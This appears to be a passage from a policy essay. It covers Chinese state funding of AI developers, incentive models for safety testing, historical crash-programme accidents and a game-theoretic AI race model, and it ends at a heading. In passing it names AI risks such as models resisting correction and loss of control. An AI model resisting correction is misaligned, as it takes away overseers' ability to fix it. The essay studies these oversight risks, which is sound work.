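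Pan had a reason to present Chinese finance favourably, since he was contrasting it with unnamed countries where AI investment depends on risky borrowing. Some of the equity also has a feature of debt. TechNode's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI brings in China AI fund with RMB1.4 billion investment* (2026) reported that the state fund received redemption rights, which let an investor make a company buy back the investor's shares in agreed circumstances. A private investor in the same deal also received these rights, so they are not unique to state funding. Still, no public evidence contradicts Pan's main point about the model developers.

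The rise from 79% to 90% may not mean that the state committed more money. If state commitments had stayed the same between 2021 and 2025, a 58% fall in everyone else's would have produced the same rise. Chen describes western venture capital and private Chinese wealth pulling back. The government added to this retreat in late April 2026, when its planning agency told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance not to accept American capital without clearance, according to Fortune (2026).

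### What the money does to the Gerschenkron forecast

State banks have not replaced private capital in funding Chinese model developers, contrary to the broad version of the forecast about lagging powers. Rich internet companies and a hedge fund could pay for the early work, and outside investors were eager to pay for more. Yicai Global reported that DeepSeek first sought 50 billion yuan in its second round and ended up with about twice that.

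The narrower version, which expects state money mainly for very large projects such as chip factories, fits the evidence better. The third phase of the national chip fund started in 2024 with 344 billion yuan, nearly six times the capital of the AI fund, which it also backs. The government also supplies customers for Chinese chipmakers. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) describes procurement rules, tax breaks and informal guidance that steer state-linked data centres away from Nvidia and towards Huawei and other domestic suppliers. The Russian state treated its early steel and railway suppliers in much the same way.

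State-owned companies took a larger part in DeepSeek's second funding round than in its first, even as Chinese models drew closer to American ones in the first half of 2026. If lag alone explained the state's role, that role should have shrunk. The round may simply have been too large for private investors to fill comfortably, or phone companies may have wanted a share in a supplier. But the increase would also be expected if the government wants influence over a laboratory because the laboratory has become important.

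For safety, the amount of state money matters less than what a laboratory would lose by displeasing officials. DeepSeek could do without the AI fund's 980 million yuan, but would find it much harder to go without chips, electricity, permission to release a model or approval for a stock listing. Japan's trade ministry had this sort of power in the 1950s. If Chinese officials push laboratories to speed up or slow down, they will probably do it by controlling permissions and scarce inputs.

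### The whole-of-nation system and the new Five-Year Plan

This kind of coordination is officially called the "new whole-of-nation system", which means pooling state, company and university resources behind a national technical goal. The word "new" distinguishes it from the planned-economy version, in which the government gave orders to its own institutes and factories. According to Johnson (2025) in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, the state now builds computing centres, funds research programmes and competitions, and sets standards for evaluating models and for safety and ethics, while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance are supposed to turn breakthroughs into products on a large scale.

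China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature approved in March 2026, sets the system's goals for 2026 to 2030. AI appears in it more than fifty times, nearly five times as often as in the previous plan, according to American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that the plan also commits China to "extraordinary measures" in its bid to lead in AI, quantum technology and other advanced fields.

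The phrase comes from the Communist Party's October 2025 recommendations for the plan, where the sentence about extraordinary measures also covers the whole-of-nation system. That sentence calls for decisive breakthroughs in integrated circuits, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. AI models are not on the list, so the phrase probably does not announce a crash programme for AI. The Party used its most urgent language for the things China has trouble buying abroad, which again fits the narrower forecast.

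Observers disagree about the plan's tone. Meicen Sun, an information scientist quoted by MIT FutureTech, sees new confidence that China can lead, whereas five years earlier policymakers mainly wanted not to fall too far behind. *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (Chen 2026), a commentary by an equity analyst, calls the tone on AI "remarkably subdued". Officials wrote the plan when the best Chinese model was only a few points behind on the main public ranking, and they might have written a different one if the gap had been like the one in December.

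### Is the effort concentrated?

Chinese chip policy is fairly close to a crash programme, and planners designed the country's computing network centrally. Under the Eastern Data, Western Computing project, which began in 2022, they chose eight national hubs and ten data-centre clusters so that computing work could move from the crowded coast to inland provinces with cheap land and power.

Competing companies develop the models, in an arrangement that looks nothing like a crash programme. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology counted more than 6,600 AI companies in June 2026. The national AI fund has invested in two direct competitors, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Yu calls this arrangement "managed pluralism" and quotes the official slogan that the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show.

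Local governments scatter the funding further. Guangzhou has its own AI fund of 20 billion yuan, or $2.9 billion (Song, *Guangzhou Forms USD2.9 billion Fund*, April 2026), and Hangzhou is preparing one worth about $13 billion. Many cities also issue computing vouchers, which usually cover 30 to 60% of the cost of renting computing power to train a model. Most are worth between $140,000 and $200,000, though Hangzhou has offered up to $1.1 million. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of its 2024 model V3 used about $5.6 million of computing, not counting earlier experiments. The vouchers help startups adapt existing models for hospitals or factories, but they are too small to pay for training a frontier model.

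Central and local aims can clash. In July 2025 Xi Jinping complained about duplication, a familiar result of Chinese industrial policy, asking whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. Yet some of the division of labour he wanted had already emerged without detailed orders. Guizhou, a poor, mountainous province with cheap hydroelectric power, has more than fifty data centres and no frontier laboratory. American Affairs puts the data centres' combined AI capacity at the equivalent of 47,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a quarter of what Elon Musk's xAI has at a single site in Memphis.

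The government concentrates its effort in hardware but spreads model development across many laboratories. The spreading may be deliberate, since officials need several laboratories to make comparisons, as Korean officials did with exporters. It is also wasteful when chips are scarce. Dividing chips among dozens of developers and cities would make little sense if the government believed that one enormous training run would decide the contest with the United States.

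Spreading AI development across many laboratories and cities has mixed effects on safety. It keeps any single laboratory from becoming too important for officials to stop, as Daewoo did in Korea. But it also gives inspectors many more developers to watch, and a company that dislikes one city's conditions can move to another.

### Racing to general intelligence or spreading AI through the economy

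Chinese officials' goals for AI should shape what they reward, but specialists disagree about those goals. Johnson argues that the leadership is pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can outperform human experts in almost every field. He traces this aim from a 2017 national plan, which listed general AI theory among its research targets, to an institute for general AI that Beijing's city government and national ministries backed in 2020. In April 2025 Xi urged the Politburo to seize the initiative in AI. Johnson sees frontier research and everyday use as parts of one strategy, because wide use brings in money and political support while research keeps the technology under Chinese control.

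In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026), Chan told a committee of the US Congress that achieving AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers. His earlier essay for Brookings, *China is running multiple AI races* (2026), argued that Chinese developers are competing instead on efficiency, adoption and the integration of AI into physical machines. Official targets support his view. The AI Plus plan of August 2025 aims for AI to reach 70% integration in six key areas by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and neither target requires matching the best American model.

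Much of the evidence for Johnson's reading consists of official phrases. He finds AGI ambitions in a 2018 speech by Xi, although he grants that Xi did not use the term. The Chinese term he translates as AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI, which could describe any modern chatbot. Chan's evidence also has a weakness. A country short of advanced chips would emphasise cheap models and wide use whatever its final goal, because that is what it can do now. Its priorities would be better evidence of that goal if the shortage eased.

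The laboratories often have more ambitious goals than those in the official documents. The heads of Moonshot and Zhipu have said that they are trying to build AGI. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg News, reported in July that DeepSeek's managers had told potential investors they would put groundbreaking research ahead of short-term commercial returns. The national AI fund invested in DeepSeek anyway, which shows that officials are willing to support such work, though its 0.28% stake is too small to be a major commitment.

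American Affairs concludes that the central government has not settled on one approach and is allowing several. This explanation fits the spending best, because the money, targets and local subsidies mostly favour spreading AI through the economy, while the state keeps small stakes in laboratories with larger ambitions. If the government gathered scarce chips for a single laboratory's training run, that would be strong evidence for Johnson's view.

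The two aims would also produce different safety problems. Officials racing to AGI would be tempted to cut short tests for dangerous abilities and loss of control. Those who want AI used in 90% of some activity by 2030 have a reason to insist on reliability, since factories and hospitals will not use a system that keeps failing. But they also have a reason to overlook weak systems as the deadline nears.

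### How a funder's measure changes a laboratory's work

A funder can reduce safety without opposing it if benchmark rankings are public but the quality of a laboratory's safety testing is not.

Suppose a laboratory has ten months before its next release and divides them between raising its scores and testing for dangerous behaviour. A state fund will pay it a further 200 million yuan if the new model ranks in the national top three. Without testing, the model has an 80% chance of ranking that high. Each month of testing lowers that chance by five percentage points, which costs the laboratory 10 million yuan in expected payment. Testing also benefits the laboratory, because accidents would drive away customers. The first month of testing avoids 16 million yuan in losses, the second 12 million, the third 8 million and the fourth 4 million. Further months add nothing.

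If no payment depended on rank, the laboratory would test for four months, since each month brings some benefit. With the payment, it stops after two, because a third month of testing would bring 8 million yuan in benefit and cost 10 million.

Now the fund adds a condition. It will pay only if the model reaches the top three and an independent evaluator also approves the testing. The chance of approval is 20% for each month of testing, up to a maximum of 80%. If *s* is the number of months and *B* the laboratory's own benefit, its expected gain in millions of yuan changes from

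200 × (0.80 − 0.05*s*) + *B*

to

200 × (0.80 − 0.05*s*) × (chance of approval) + *B*.

| Months of testing | Chance of top three | Own benefit | Expected gain, rank only | Chance of approval | Expected gain with safety condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0 | 160 | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 75% | 16 | 166 | 20% | 46 |
| 2 | 70% | 28 | **168** | 40% | 84 |
| 3 | 65% | 36 | 166 | 60% | 114 |
| 4 | 60% | 40 | 160 | 80% | **136** |
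| 5 | 55% | 40 | 150 | 80% | 128 |

The condition brings the laboratory back to four months of testing only because the evaluator can tell thorough testing from superficial testing. If the evaluator approved any laboratory that handed in a safety report, the laboratory would write the report and go back to two months.

A smaller payment has less effect on how long a laboratory tests. If the instalment were 20 million yuan, a month of testing would reduce the expected payment by only 1 million, and the laboratory would test for four months with or without a condition. DeepSeek is closer to this case. The AI fund's investment was less than 1% of what the company raised a few months later, so the fund alone can do little to make DeepSeek more or less careful. An official who decides which laboratory gets a large block of scarce chips could have a large effect in either direction.

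The condition also lowers the laboratory's best expected gain from 168 million yuan to 136 million. The laboratory would rather take money from a city that funds it based on rank alone, and Chinese cities compete for AI companies, so a safety condition would have to apply nationally to have much effect. The same incentives can arise without a lagging power or even a state, because private investors and customers also watch the rankings. A catch-up strategy might add a larger payment and a government that cares more about rank.

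### When one state is investor, promoter and regulator

The state could write such a condition into its investments, but it would have to enforce it against a company it partly owns and wants to succeed. Cao (2025), in *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects*, reported that the national AI fund operates under the guidance of the finance ministry and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The industry ministry also led a plan to deploy 1,000 industrial AI agents in manufacturing by 2027, and it has a committee that sets technical standards for humanoid robots. So the same ministry helps choose investments, promotes the use of the products and writes some of the rules for them. A separate body, the Cyberspace Administration of China, handles pre-launch security assessments, but it answers to the same leadership.

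The money at stake in this conflict is small so far. If the AI fund has kept its DeepSeek shares, the second funding round raised their value from 980 million yuan to about 1.4 billion. A safety scandal that halved the company's valuation would cost the fund about 700 million yuan, which is trivial for a national government.

Officials' careers are probably a stronger motive. Local officials win promotion by delivering visible results in favoured industries while in office, according to American Affairs, and provinces that want national AI money usually have to commit their own. An official who has persuaded a city to back a laboratory gains from its next release. If that release is delayed because an inspector finds that the model helps hackers, the official is embarrassed immediately, while the benefit goes to possible victims elsewhere, perhaps after the official has moved on.

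State ownership could also make a laboratory safer. A private shareholder can lose no more than its investment, but a government also has to deal with the damage from an accident, so it has a reason to care about harms that Tencent could ignore. Shares can also give the state access to information that a company would not publish. A redemption right like the one in the Kling deal could include a safety condition, so that the state gets its money back if a company hides a serious failure. TechNode's report gives only the price and size of the stakes and mentions that the right exists, so it does not show whether anyone considered such a condition.

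Leading countries also face the conflict between promoting an industry and regulating it. The US Atomic Energy Commission did both for civilian nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, and Washington has recently bought stakes in chip and rare-earth companies. The key question in each case is whether the regulators can overrule the promoters. Good evidence that they can in China would be a case in which the Cyberspace Administration held back a model made by a company that the AI fund partly owns, because of the model's capabilities rather than its political content.

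## What crash programmes have done to safety

Older crash programmes show what happens when nobody can overrule the officials promoting a project and, in a few cases, when somebody can. They test the pessimistic forecast more directly than steel or export drives do, because their staff handled plutonium, rocket fuel or fast trains while a government hurried to catch up. Some had terrible accidents, but others under similar pressure did not, and leading countries rushed too.

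### How a crash programme works

A crash programme usually has four features. A political leader sets the deadline, often to suit an anniversary or a rival's schedule. The programme has priority over other users, so if it needs the same alloy as a tractor factory, it gets the alloy first. Secrecy keeps outsiders away and limits what each worker knows. And one chain of command runs from the workshop to a minister or party leader, who can settle in a day a dispute that would otherwise take several ministries months.

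A fixed deadline can shorten testing even if nobody decides to test less, because testing comes last. Suppose managers plan 18 months to design and build a missile and six months to test it. If the design and construction run four months late and the launch date can't move, only two months remain for tests. A 22% overrun has cut testing time by two-thirds, and a design that ran late probably needs more testing than planned.

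Warnings can also be lost before they reach the top. If a warning must go through four managers and each has an 80% chance of passing it on, it reaches the top 41% of the time. If the managers expect punishment for delays and pass on only half of what they hear, the figure falls to about 6%. Secrecy makes this worse, since workers may not know enough to recognise a danger and outsiders cannot point it out. Even when a warning arrives, the person who receives it is usually responsible for meeting the deadline and so has a reason to discount it.

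The same features can make a programme safer. Because the programme gets funding first, managers can afford backup systems and test stands that an ordinary firm might cut. A leader who would be embarrassed by a failure may insist on reliability, and subordinates will notice. After an accident, one order can stop work everywhere, whereas separate companies would each argue that their own product was safe.

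### Plutonium at Mayak

The Soviet Union began building the Mayak plutonium plant in the southern Urals in 1946, a year after American atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Stalin wanted a Soviet bomb as soon as possible and had put Lavrentiy Beria, the former head of the secret police, in charge of the project. The first reactor started in June 1948, and the first bomb test followed in August 1949.

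The historian Kate Brown writes that plant managers saved money by skimping on training, worker safety and radiation monitoring. Security officers made workers memorise complicated blueprints and kept them ignorant of what the materials could do to them. Until 1953 workers received an average of around 200 milligrays or more of external radiation a year, according to *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation*, which is about ten times the usual modern limit. In recent decades the plant's average has not exceeded 5 milligrays a year.

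Mayak also poured liquid waste into the Techa River. *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* (Standring, Dowdall and Strand, 2009) puts the total at more than 100 petabecquerels between 1949 and 1956 (a petabecquerel is 10¹⁵ atomic decays per second). About 98% of it entered the river between December 1949 and November 1951. The Soviet Union had already tested its first bomb, but the rush continued because the government now wanted an arsenal. The authorities evacuated about 7,500 people from riverside villages, mostly from 1953 onwards, after the villagers had received most of their dose.

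On 29 September 1957 a tank of highly radioactive waste exploded at Mayak. According to *Experience in Eliminating the Consequences of the 1957 Accident* (Batorshin and Mokrov, 2013), written on behalf of the company that still runs Mayak, the instruments that monitored temperature and water level failed, the cooling water stopped, the waste dried out, and the remaining salts heated up until they exploded. The blast released about 740 petabecquerels of radioactivity. About 90% settled close to the tank, and the wind spread the rest over up to 20,000 square kilometres, where 270,000 people lived.

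The company counts no deaths or cases of radiation sickness, but its count leaves out later cancers. Figures from Standring and colleagues add up to 5,800 person-sieverts, the sum of all the individual doses. That would mean about 290 deaths under a common rule of thumb of roughly one fatal cancer per 20 person-sieverts. The rule is unreliable when most people received small doses, so 290 is only a rough estimate.

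Managers restored cooling to the damaged tanks within two to three months, and by the company's count the authorities resettled 12,763 people. Keeping up routine production was among the managers' first priorities. No outside inspector could have ordered them to stop, because the ministry that produced plutonium was also responsible for safety. The explosion came eight years after the first bomb, so it is weaker evidence about deadlines than the river dumping is, but better evidence of the danger of leaving production and safety under the same officials for years.

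### Two Soviet rockets in 1960

By 1960 the Soviet Union led in space but was short of usable long-range missiles. The rocket that launched Sputnik was a poor weapon, and the government wanted a new missile, the R-16, to counter the American Atlas. Engineers had planned its first launch for July 1961. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster*, Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the missile forces, moved the launch up to before 7 November 1960, the anniversary of the revolution.

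RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster* reconstructs the last two days from documents and survivors' accounts. Crews fuelled the missile on 23 October and found a leak. Faulty wiring in a control panel then caused the wrong seals to burst, so the fuelled missile could stay on the pad for at most two days. General Konstantin Gerchik, who ran the test range, later said that his team had proposed draining the fuel but their superiors refused. Witnesses recalled at least two calls from Moscow on 24 October asking when the missile would fly. Nedelin went to the pad and sat on a chair within 20 metres of the missile.

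To save time, crews were running several tests at once, and somebody had left a sequencing switch in the wrong position. About half an hour before the planned launch, an operator reset the switch, which started the second-stage engine. Its flame burned through the full fuel tank below. About 250 people were near the missile. The official death toll is 92, including Nedelin. *Challenge to Apollo*, Asif Siddiqi's history of the Soviet space programme, gives 126 and notes estimates as high as 165.

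The range's safety rules required everyone without an essential task to leave before fuelling. But neither Gerchik nor the officer in charge of the tests felt able to enforce them against Nedelin, their superior. Nedelin also chaired the commission that oversaw the launch, so the same person set the deadline, represented the customer and made the final decisions on safety.

Investigators blamed overconfident managers and a flaw in the control system. They recommended further tests and stricter safety measures, but they also wanted crews to repair the pad within 15 days and resume launches in November. The next R-16 flew in February 1961.

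That autumn Nedelin had also chaired the commission for Vostok, the project to put the first person into space. Soviet leaders wanted the flight in December 1960, ahead of the American Mercury project. In September Vostok's chief designer, Sergei Korolev, and his colleagues listed the backups and safety measures for each major system. They warned that the missile industry's usual practices were not good enough, because this time failure was unacceptable. The R-16 disaster delayed the work, and two test flights with dogs failed in December. The commission gave up the December date and scheduled two more flights without a crew. Yuri Gagarin flew in April 1961, still three weeks before the first American.

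The missile and Vostok programmes both had a political deadline, secrecy and a single chain of command, but failure had different consequences for the people in charge. A missile could blow up on its first test and still become a useful weapon. The Vostok flight was largely for prestige, so the pilot's death would have defeated its purpose.

### China's bomb and satellite

The Chinese government later named its early work on nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite "Two Bombs, One Satellite". The Soviet Union helped at first but withdrew in 1959 and 1960. In 1962 the Communist Party set up a special commission under Premier Zhou Enlai that could draw on people and materials from across the government. The nuclear ministry aimed to test a bomb by 1964. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967, and it launched a satellite in 1970.

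Officials did slow down when the technology was not ready. A 1958 plan called for a satellite launch before 1 October 1959, the tenth anniversary of the People's Republic. In January 1959 Zhang Jingfu, who was in charge of the research, postponed it so that engineers could first work on simpler rockets. After the DF-2 missile crashed on its first flight in 1962, engineers spent two years redesigning it and testing it on the ground before it flew successfully. Zhou told the bomb makers to be so thorough that nothing could go wrong. But officials also took great risks. In October 1966 China flew a missile with a live nuclear warhead over its own territory, where a guidance failure could have dropped it on inhabited land.

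Outside the weapons programme, officials under the same government failed to pass on bad news, with catastrophic results. During the Great Leap Forward, a campaign for very rapid industrialisation that began in 1958, local officials competed to report impossibly large harvests, a practice known as "launching satellites", after Sputnik. The state collected grain based on these false figures, and most estimates of deaths in the resulting famine run from 15 million to 45 million. One reason the weapons programme dealt with its failures more honestly may be that officials could not fake a nuclear explosion the way they could a harvest.

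Historians know of no accident in the Chinese programme comparable to the Nedelin disaster. This is only modest evidence of care, because many archives remain closed. China also tested nuclear bombs in the open air until 1980, and outside researchers have had little chance to measure how the fallout affected people nearby.

### High-speed rail before and after Wenzhou

Chinese high-speed rail is a civilian case that is much better documented publicly. The Ministry of Railways planned the lines, ran the trains and regulated their safety. By the end of 2010 it had laid 8,358 km of high-speed track, according to AsiaNews' *China now "admits" that high speed trains are not safe*. The minister, Liu Zhijun, boasted that trains on the Beijing–Shanghai line could run at up to 380 km/h. Liu lost the post in a corruption investigation in February 2011. Shine's *High-speed railways to slow down* notes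 that his successor, Sheng Guangzu, promoted lower speeds from the start. When the Beijing–Shanghai line opened that June, its trains ran at about 300 km/h.

On 23 July 2011 lightning struck the line near Wenzhou. One train lost power, damaged signalling equipment wrongly showed the track as clear, and a second train hit the first from behind. The collision killed 40 people and injured 172. Engineers normally design railway signals to turn red when they fail, so this was a basic error. Railway Gazette reported that official investigators found "serious design flaws" in the equipment and sloppy management. Claims Journal's *China Blames 54 Officials for Bullet Train Crash* (2011) adds that they found a string of errors in how officials had bought the equipment. The State Council, China's cabinet, named Liu as one of three people mainly responsible, according to Beijing Review (2011).

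Within three weeks of the crash, the State Council decided to lower top speeds from 350 to 300 km/h on the fastest lines and from 250 to 200 on others. It also ordered new safety reviews and stopped approving new projects (China Daily, *Bullet trains told to reduce speed*, 2011). *Has the Wenzhou Train Crash Derailed China's High-Speed Railway Plan* (Yang and Cao, 2012) says the government admitted it had expanded the network too quickly. Construction then slowed, both because of safety concerns and because the railway ministry was struggling to pay its debts. In 2013 the government abolished the ministry and separated the train operator from the regulator.

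In September 2017 the railway raised the top speed between Beijing and Shanghai to 350 km/h, which cut an hour from the journey, according to GBH's *New bullet trains to put China out front on high speed rail* (2017). By the end of 2025 the high-speed network had more than 50,000 km of track, about six times its 2010 length, according to Xinhua's *China's railway network handles record 4.13 billion passenger trips* (2026). Planners now want trains that run at 400 km/h, Global Times' *China to advance 400-km/h rail technology* (2026) reported. No comparable collision appears to have happened on the high-speed network since Wenzhou.

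Central control had let Liu push for speed, and it also let the State Council slow trains nationwide with one decision. But the council acted after a public disaster, and Sheng's efforts earlier that year had produced only part of the change.

### Why Chinese nuclear power is a counter-case

China also came late to nuclear power, but it built its industry far more cautiously than the Soviet Union built Mayak. It set up a regulator, the National Nuclear Safety Administration, in 1984, seven years before its first power reactor produced electricity. China based many of its rules on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency and bought reactors from France, Canada, Russia and the United States. Like Gerschenkron's latecomers, it could borrow machines that others had spent decades improving, and it could also borrow safety rules that other countries had written after their own accidents.

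By early 2011 China had more than 25 reactors under construction. That January the State Council's research office warned that growing too fast would strain the supply of good components, and it recommended a more independent regulator. On 16 March, five days after the earthquake and tsunami that wrecked Japan's Fukushima plant, the State Council suspended approvals of new plants and ordered inspections of existing and unfinished ones. It lifted the suspension in October 2012, but only for coastal sites and newer designs, and approved few reactors until 2015. China set a 2020 target of 58 gigawatts, below the 70 or more that officials had earlier discussed, and missed it.

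A company needs permission from China's nuclear regulator to choose a site, build, load fuel and operate, and the regulator's inspectors can order work to stop. But the regulator has not always been as strict as foreign operators. When fuel rods leaked at the Taishan plant in 2021, it judged that the reactor could keep running within its limits. Électricité de France, a minority owner, said that it would have shut down a French reactor in that condition. The Chinese operator shut the reactor down about a week later.

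Chinese authorities report no event above level 1 on the seven-level international scale for nuclear incidents. They rate the events themselves, but a large release of radiation would be hard to hide from monitors abroad. The case counts against the claim that a late developer under one-party rule will necessarily neglect safety. It is weaker evidence that a regulator can overrule the promoters, because the State Council ordered the longest pause. China also had coal, so it could wait for new reactors fairly easily. Leaders who thought a year's delay in AI would decide their country's future would find a similar pause much harder to accept.

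### Leaders have rushed too

The American plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, was built in a wartime crash programme whose leaders feared that Germany might be ahead. In 1945 its chimneys released about 20 petabecquerels of radioactive iodine, largely because operators processed fuel after only a short cooling period. The programme could also be cautious. DuPont, which built Hanford, gave the first reactor about 500 more fuel channels than many physicists thought necessary. When the reactor unexpectedly stalled in September 1944, operators used the extra channels to add enough fuel to keep it running.

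Workers at the Soviet plutonium plant Mayak received substantially larger radiation doses than workers at its American counterpart, Hanford, according to *Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models*. This is a rare direct comparison between a leader and a follower doing the same job. The paper attributes the Mayak doses to inadequate knowledge of the materials, whereas Brown emphasises haste, thrift and secrecy. Stalin's government was also far more willing to sacrifice its workers, so the lag alone cannot explain the difference.

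President Kennedy set a public deadline for Apollo in 1961, when he promised to land a man on the Moon by the end of the decade. The United States trailed in human spaceflight then, though it had probably taken the lead by 1967. On 27 January that year, three astronauts died when fire broke out in their cabin during a ground test. The cabin contained pure oxygen under pressure, and the crew could not open its inward-opening hatch in time. NASA had not classed the test as hazardous, because the rocket held no fuel. More than a year earlier, a NASA review had found serious management and quality problems at the company building the spacecraft.

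NASA then flew no astronauts for 20 months. Engineers redesigned the hatch, removed flammable materials and changed the cabin atmosphere for launch, while Congress held hearings and created an outside safety panel. NASA still met Kennedy's deadline, in July 1969.

Britain, a democracy trying to catch up in nuclear weapons, had a reactor fire at its Windscale plant in October 1957, eleven days after the Mayak explosion. Engineers had been pushing the reactors hard to make material for a hydrogen bomb. The fire released far less radioactive material than the Mayak explosion, partly because the physicist John Cockcroft had earlier insisted on fitting the chimneys with filters, which colleagues called "Cockcroft's Follies".

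| Programme | Who set the deadline | Who could stop work | What failed | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayak | Stalin and Beria, later the ministry | Officials responsible for output | Waste disposal, then tank cooling | Cooling repaired, production continued |
| R-16 missile | Nedelin, under pressure from Moscow | Nedelin and his superiors | Control system and pad safety; at least 92 dead | More tests, next launch in about three months |
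| Two Bombs, One Satellite | Party leaders and the nuclear ministry | Zhou's commission | An early missile; no known major disaster | Two years of redesign and ground tests |
| High-speed rail | Ministry of Railways | The ministry and the State Council | Signalling; 40 dead | Lower speeds, then a separate regulator |
| Chinese nuclear power | Government planners | The regulator and the State Council | No major accident reported | Approvals paused after Fukushima |
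| Hanford | US Army leaders | The Army and DuPont | Control of iodine releases | Longer cooling and better filters |
| Apollo | President Kennedy | NASA managers | Cabin fire; three dead | 20-month pause, redesign and an outside panel |

The length of the response correlates more closely with whether the accident was secret than with whether the programme was behind its rivals. Officials stopped or slowed the whole programme after the public accidents at Wenzhou and in Apollo, but repaired the damage and carried on after the secret ones at Mayak and on the R-16 pad. These cases are too few to settle the matter, though a plausible reason for the difference is that officials who have to answer to a frightened public cannot simply resume work.

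### Remembered disasters and forgotten successes

A list of famous accidents is not enough to work out how dangerous crash programmes are, because it leaves out the hurried projects that finished safely. If 80% of all large state projects were hurried and haste had no effect on accidents, about 80% of disasters would still happen in hurried projects, and a historian who studied only disasters would probably blame the haste.

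Japan built its first bullet train line in about five years without neglecting safety. The country was still catching up with the West economically, and it finished the line in time for the Tokyo Olympics of October 1964. The railway ran trains below their intended speed for the first year while the track settled. No passenger on Japan's bullet trains has died in a collision or derailment since the line opened.

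An accident's fame is also a poor guide to the harm it caused. Yang and Cao mention a 2008 crash on an ordinary Chinese line that killed 72 people, nearly twice as many as died at Wenzhou, but it changed policy far less. At Mayak, routine dumping put more radioactivity into the Techa River than the 1957 explosion spread beyond the site, though the materials and their effects differed.

Secrecy can bias the record in the other direction, because governments hide some disasters. Most people in the West first heard of the Mayak explosion in 1976, from the exiled Soviet biologist Zhores Medvedev, and the Soviet press did not admit until 1989 how Nedelin had died. Other accidents may still be unknown. The cases are therefore good evidence that a deadline can lead people to skip tests and that a powerful official can suppress a warning, but they cannot show how often either happens.

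### What carries over to AI

Most of these cases apply only partly to China's model developers, because they compete with one another and do not work to a single state deadline. The cases would apply more closely if the government gathered scarce chips into one national project. Any laboratory with a fixed release date, in China or the United States, already faces the same pressure to shorten testing and the same danger in letting the executive who promised the release decide whether the model is safe enough.

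An outsider will find it hard to confirm that a model will never help an attacker or resist correction, so claims about a model's safety are more like the harvest reports than the bomb tests. A government that rewards such claims may get exaggerated ones.

The power to halt everything at once carries over less well to AI. The State Council was able to slow every high-speed train because it controlled the tracks. It could also order a company to switch off a model that runs only on the company's own computers, but it could not recall an open-weight model, whose trained parameters the developer has published for anyone to run and change. The R-16 fire stayed around one launch pad, and even the Mayak plume covered a definite area. Copies of a flawed model could be running in thousands of companies in many countries.

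Copying has advantages for safety too. Testers can run the same model thousands of times without risking a pilot, and a developer that keeps control of its model can send a correction to every user within hours. Both help only if the developer leaves time to test and acts on what the testers find.

High-speed rail and Apollo, the programmes that improved most after an accident, had accidents that were obvious, limited and survivable. Some AI accidents may be like that. Others could resemble the contamination of the Techa River, where most of the harm came before anyone moved the villagers. After a serious loss of control, people might be unable to correct the design and try again, so a country could not rely on a first disaster to make it cautious.

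## When being behind makes a state take more risk

Stalin's bomb project and Apollo differed in too many ways for anyone to isolate how being behind affected their safety. Game theorists isolate this effect with simple models of a race. They assume that one rival has a lead and that precautions slow progress, then work out how much care each side would choose. The answers depend less on the lag itself than on how much each side fears the other's victory and whether the follower could win by cutting corners.

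### A race in which precautions cost speed

Much of the later work extends the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which reflects its talent, money and other resources, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winning team's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

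A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, a measure of how much worse it finds a rival's victory than its own. As Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, an enmity of 0.4 means a team considers a rival's victory 40% as bad as a disaster. At an enmity of 1, the team considers the two equally bad.

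Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ. Winning that way would be worth almost *s* − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader takes as much care as it can without tempting the follower to overtake, which is the point where the two values are equal:

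*s* − Δ = (1 − *e*)*s*, so *s* = Δ / *e*.

If Δ / *e* is more than 1, the leader takes every precaution.

With an enmity of 0.8 and a gap of 0.6, the leader's safety is 0.75 and the chance of disaster is 25%. If the gap narrows to 0.2, safety falls to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises to 75%. Lowering enmity to 0.4 would reduce the risk in both cases. The leader would take every precaution with a gap of 0.6, and the chance of disaster with a gap of 0.2 would fall to 50%.

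The follower takes even less care than the leader. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), which extends the model, shows that the follower's safety is 1 − *e* times the leader's, where *e* is enmity. With an enmity of 0.8, the follower's safety is 0.15 at the wider gap and 0.05 at the narrower one. But its carelessness harms nobody directly in the model, because the more capable team always wins and only the winner switches on an AI. The danger comes from a leader that drops precautions to keep a close follower from overtaking.

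Capability and safety share a scale in this model, so a gap of 0.2 means that the follower could erase the leader's advantage by skipping a fifth of all possible precautions. The size of the gap that an eight-month lag represents depends on how long taking every precaution would delay an AI model. If the delay would be two years, the gap is 0.33, and with an enmity of 0.8 the leader's safety would be about 0.42. If the delay would be only four months, the gap is 2, and the leader could take every precaution and still win even if the follower took none.

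### When a follower waits and when it gambles

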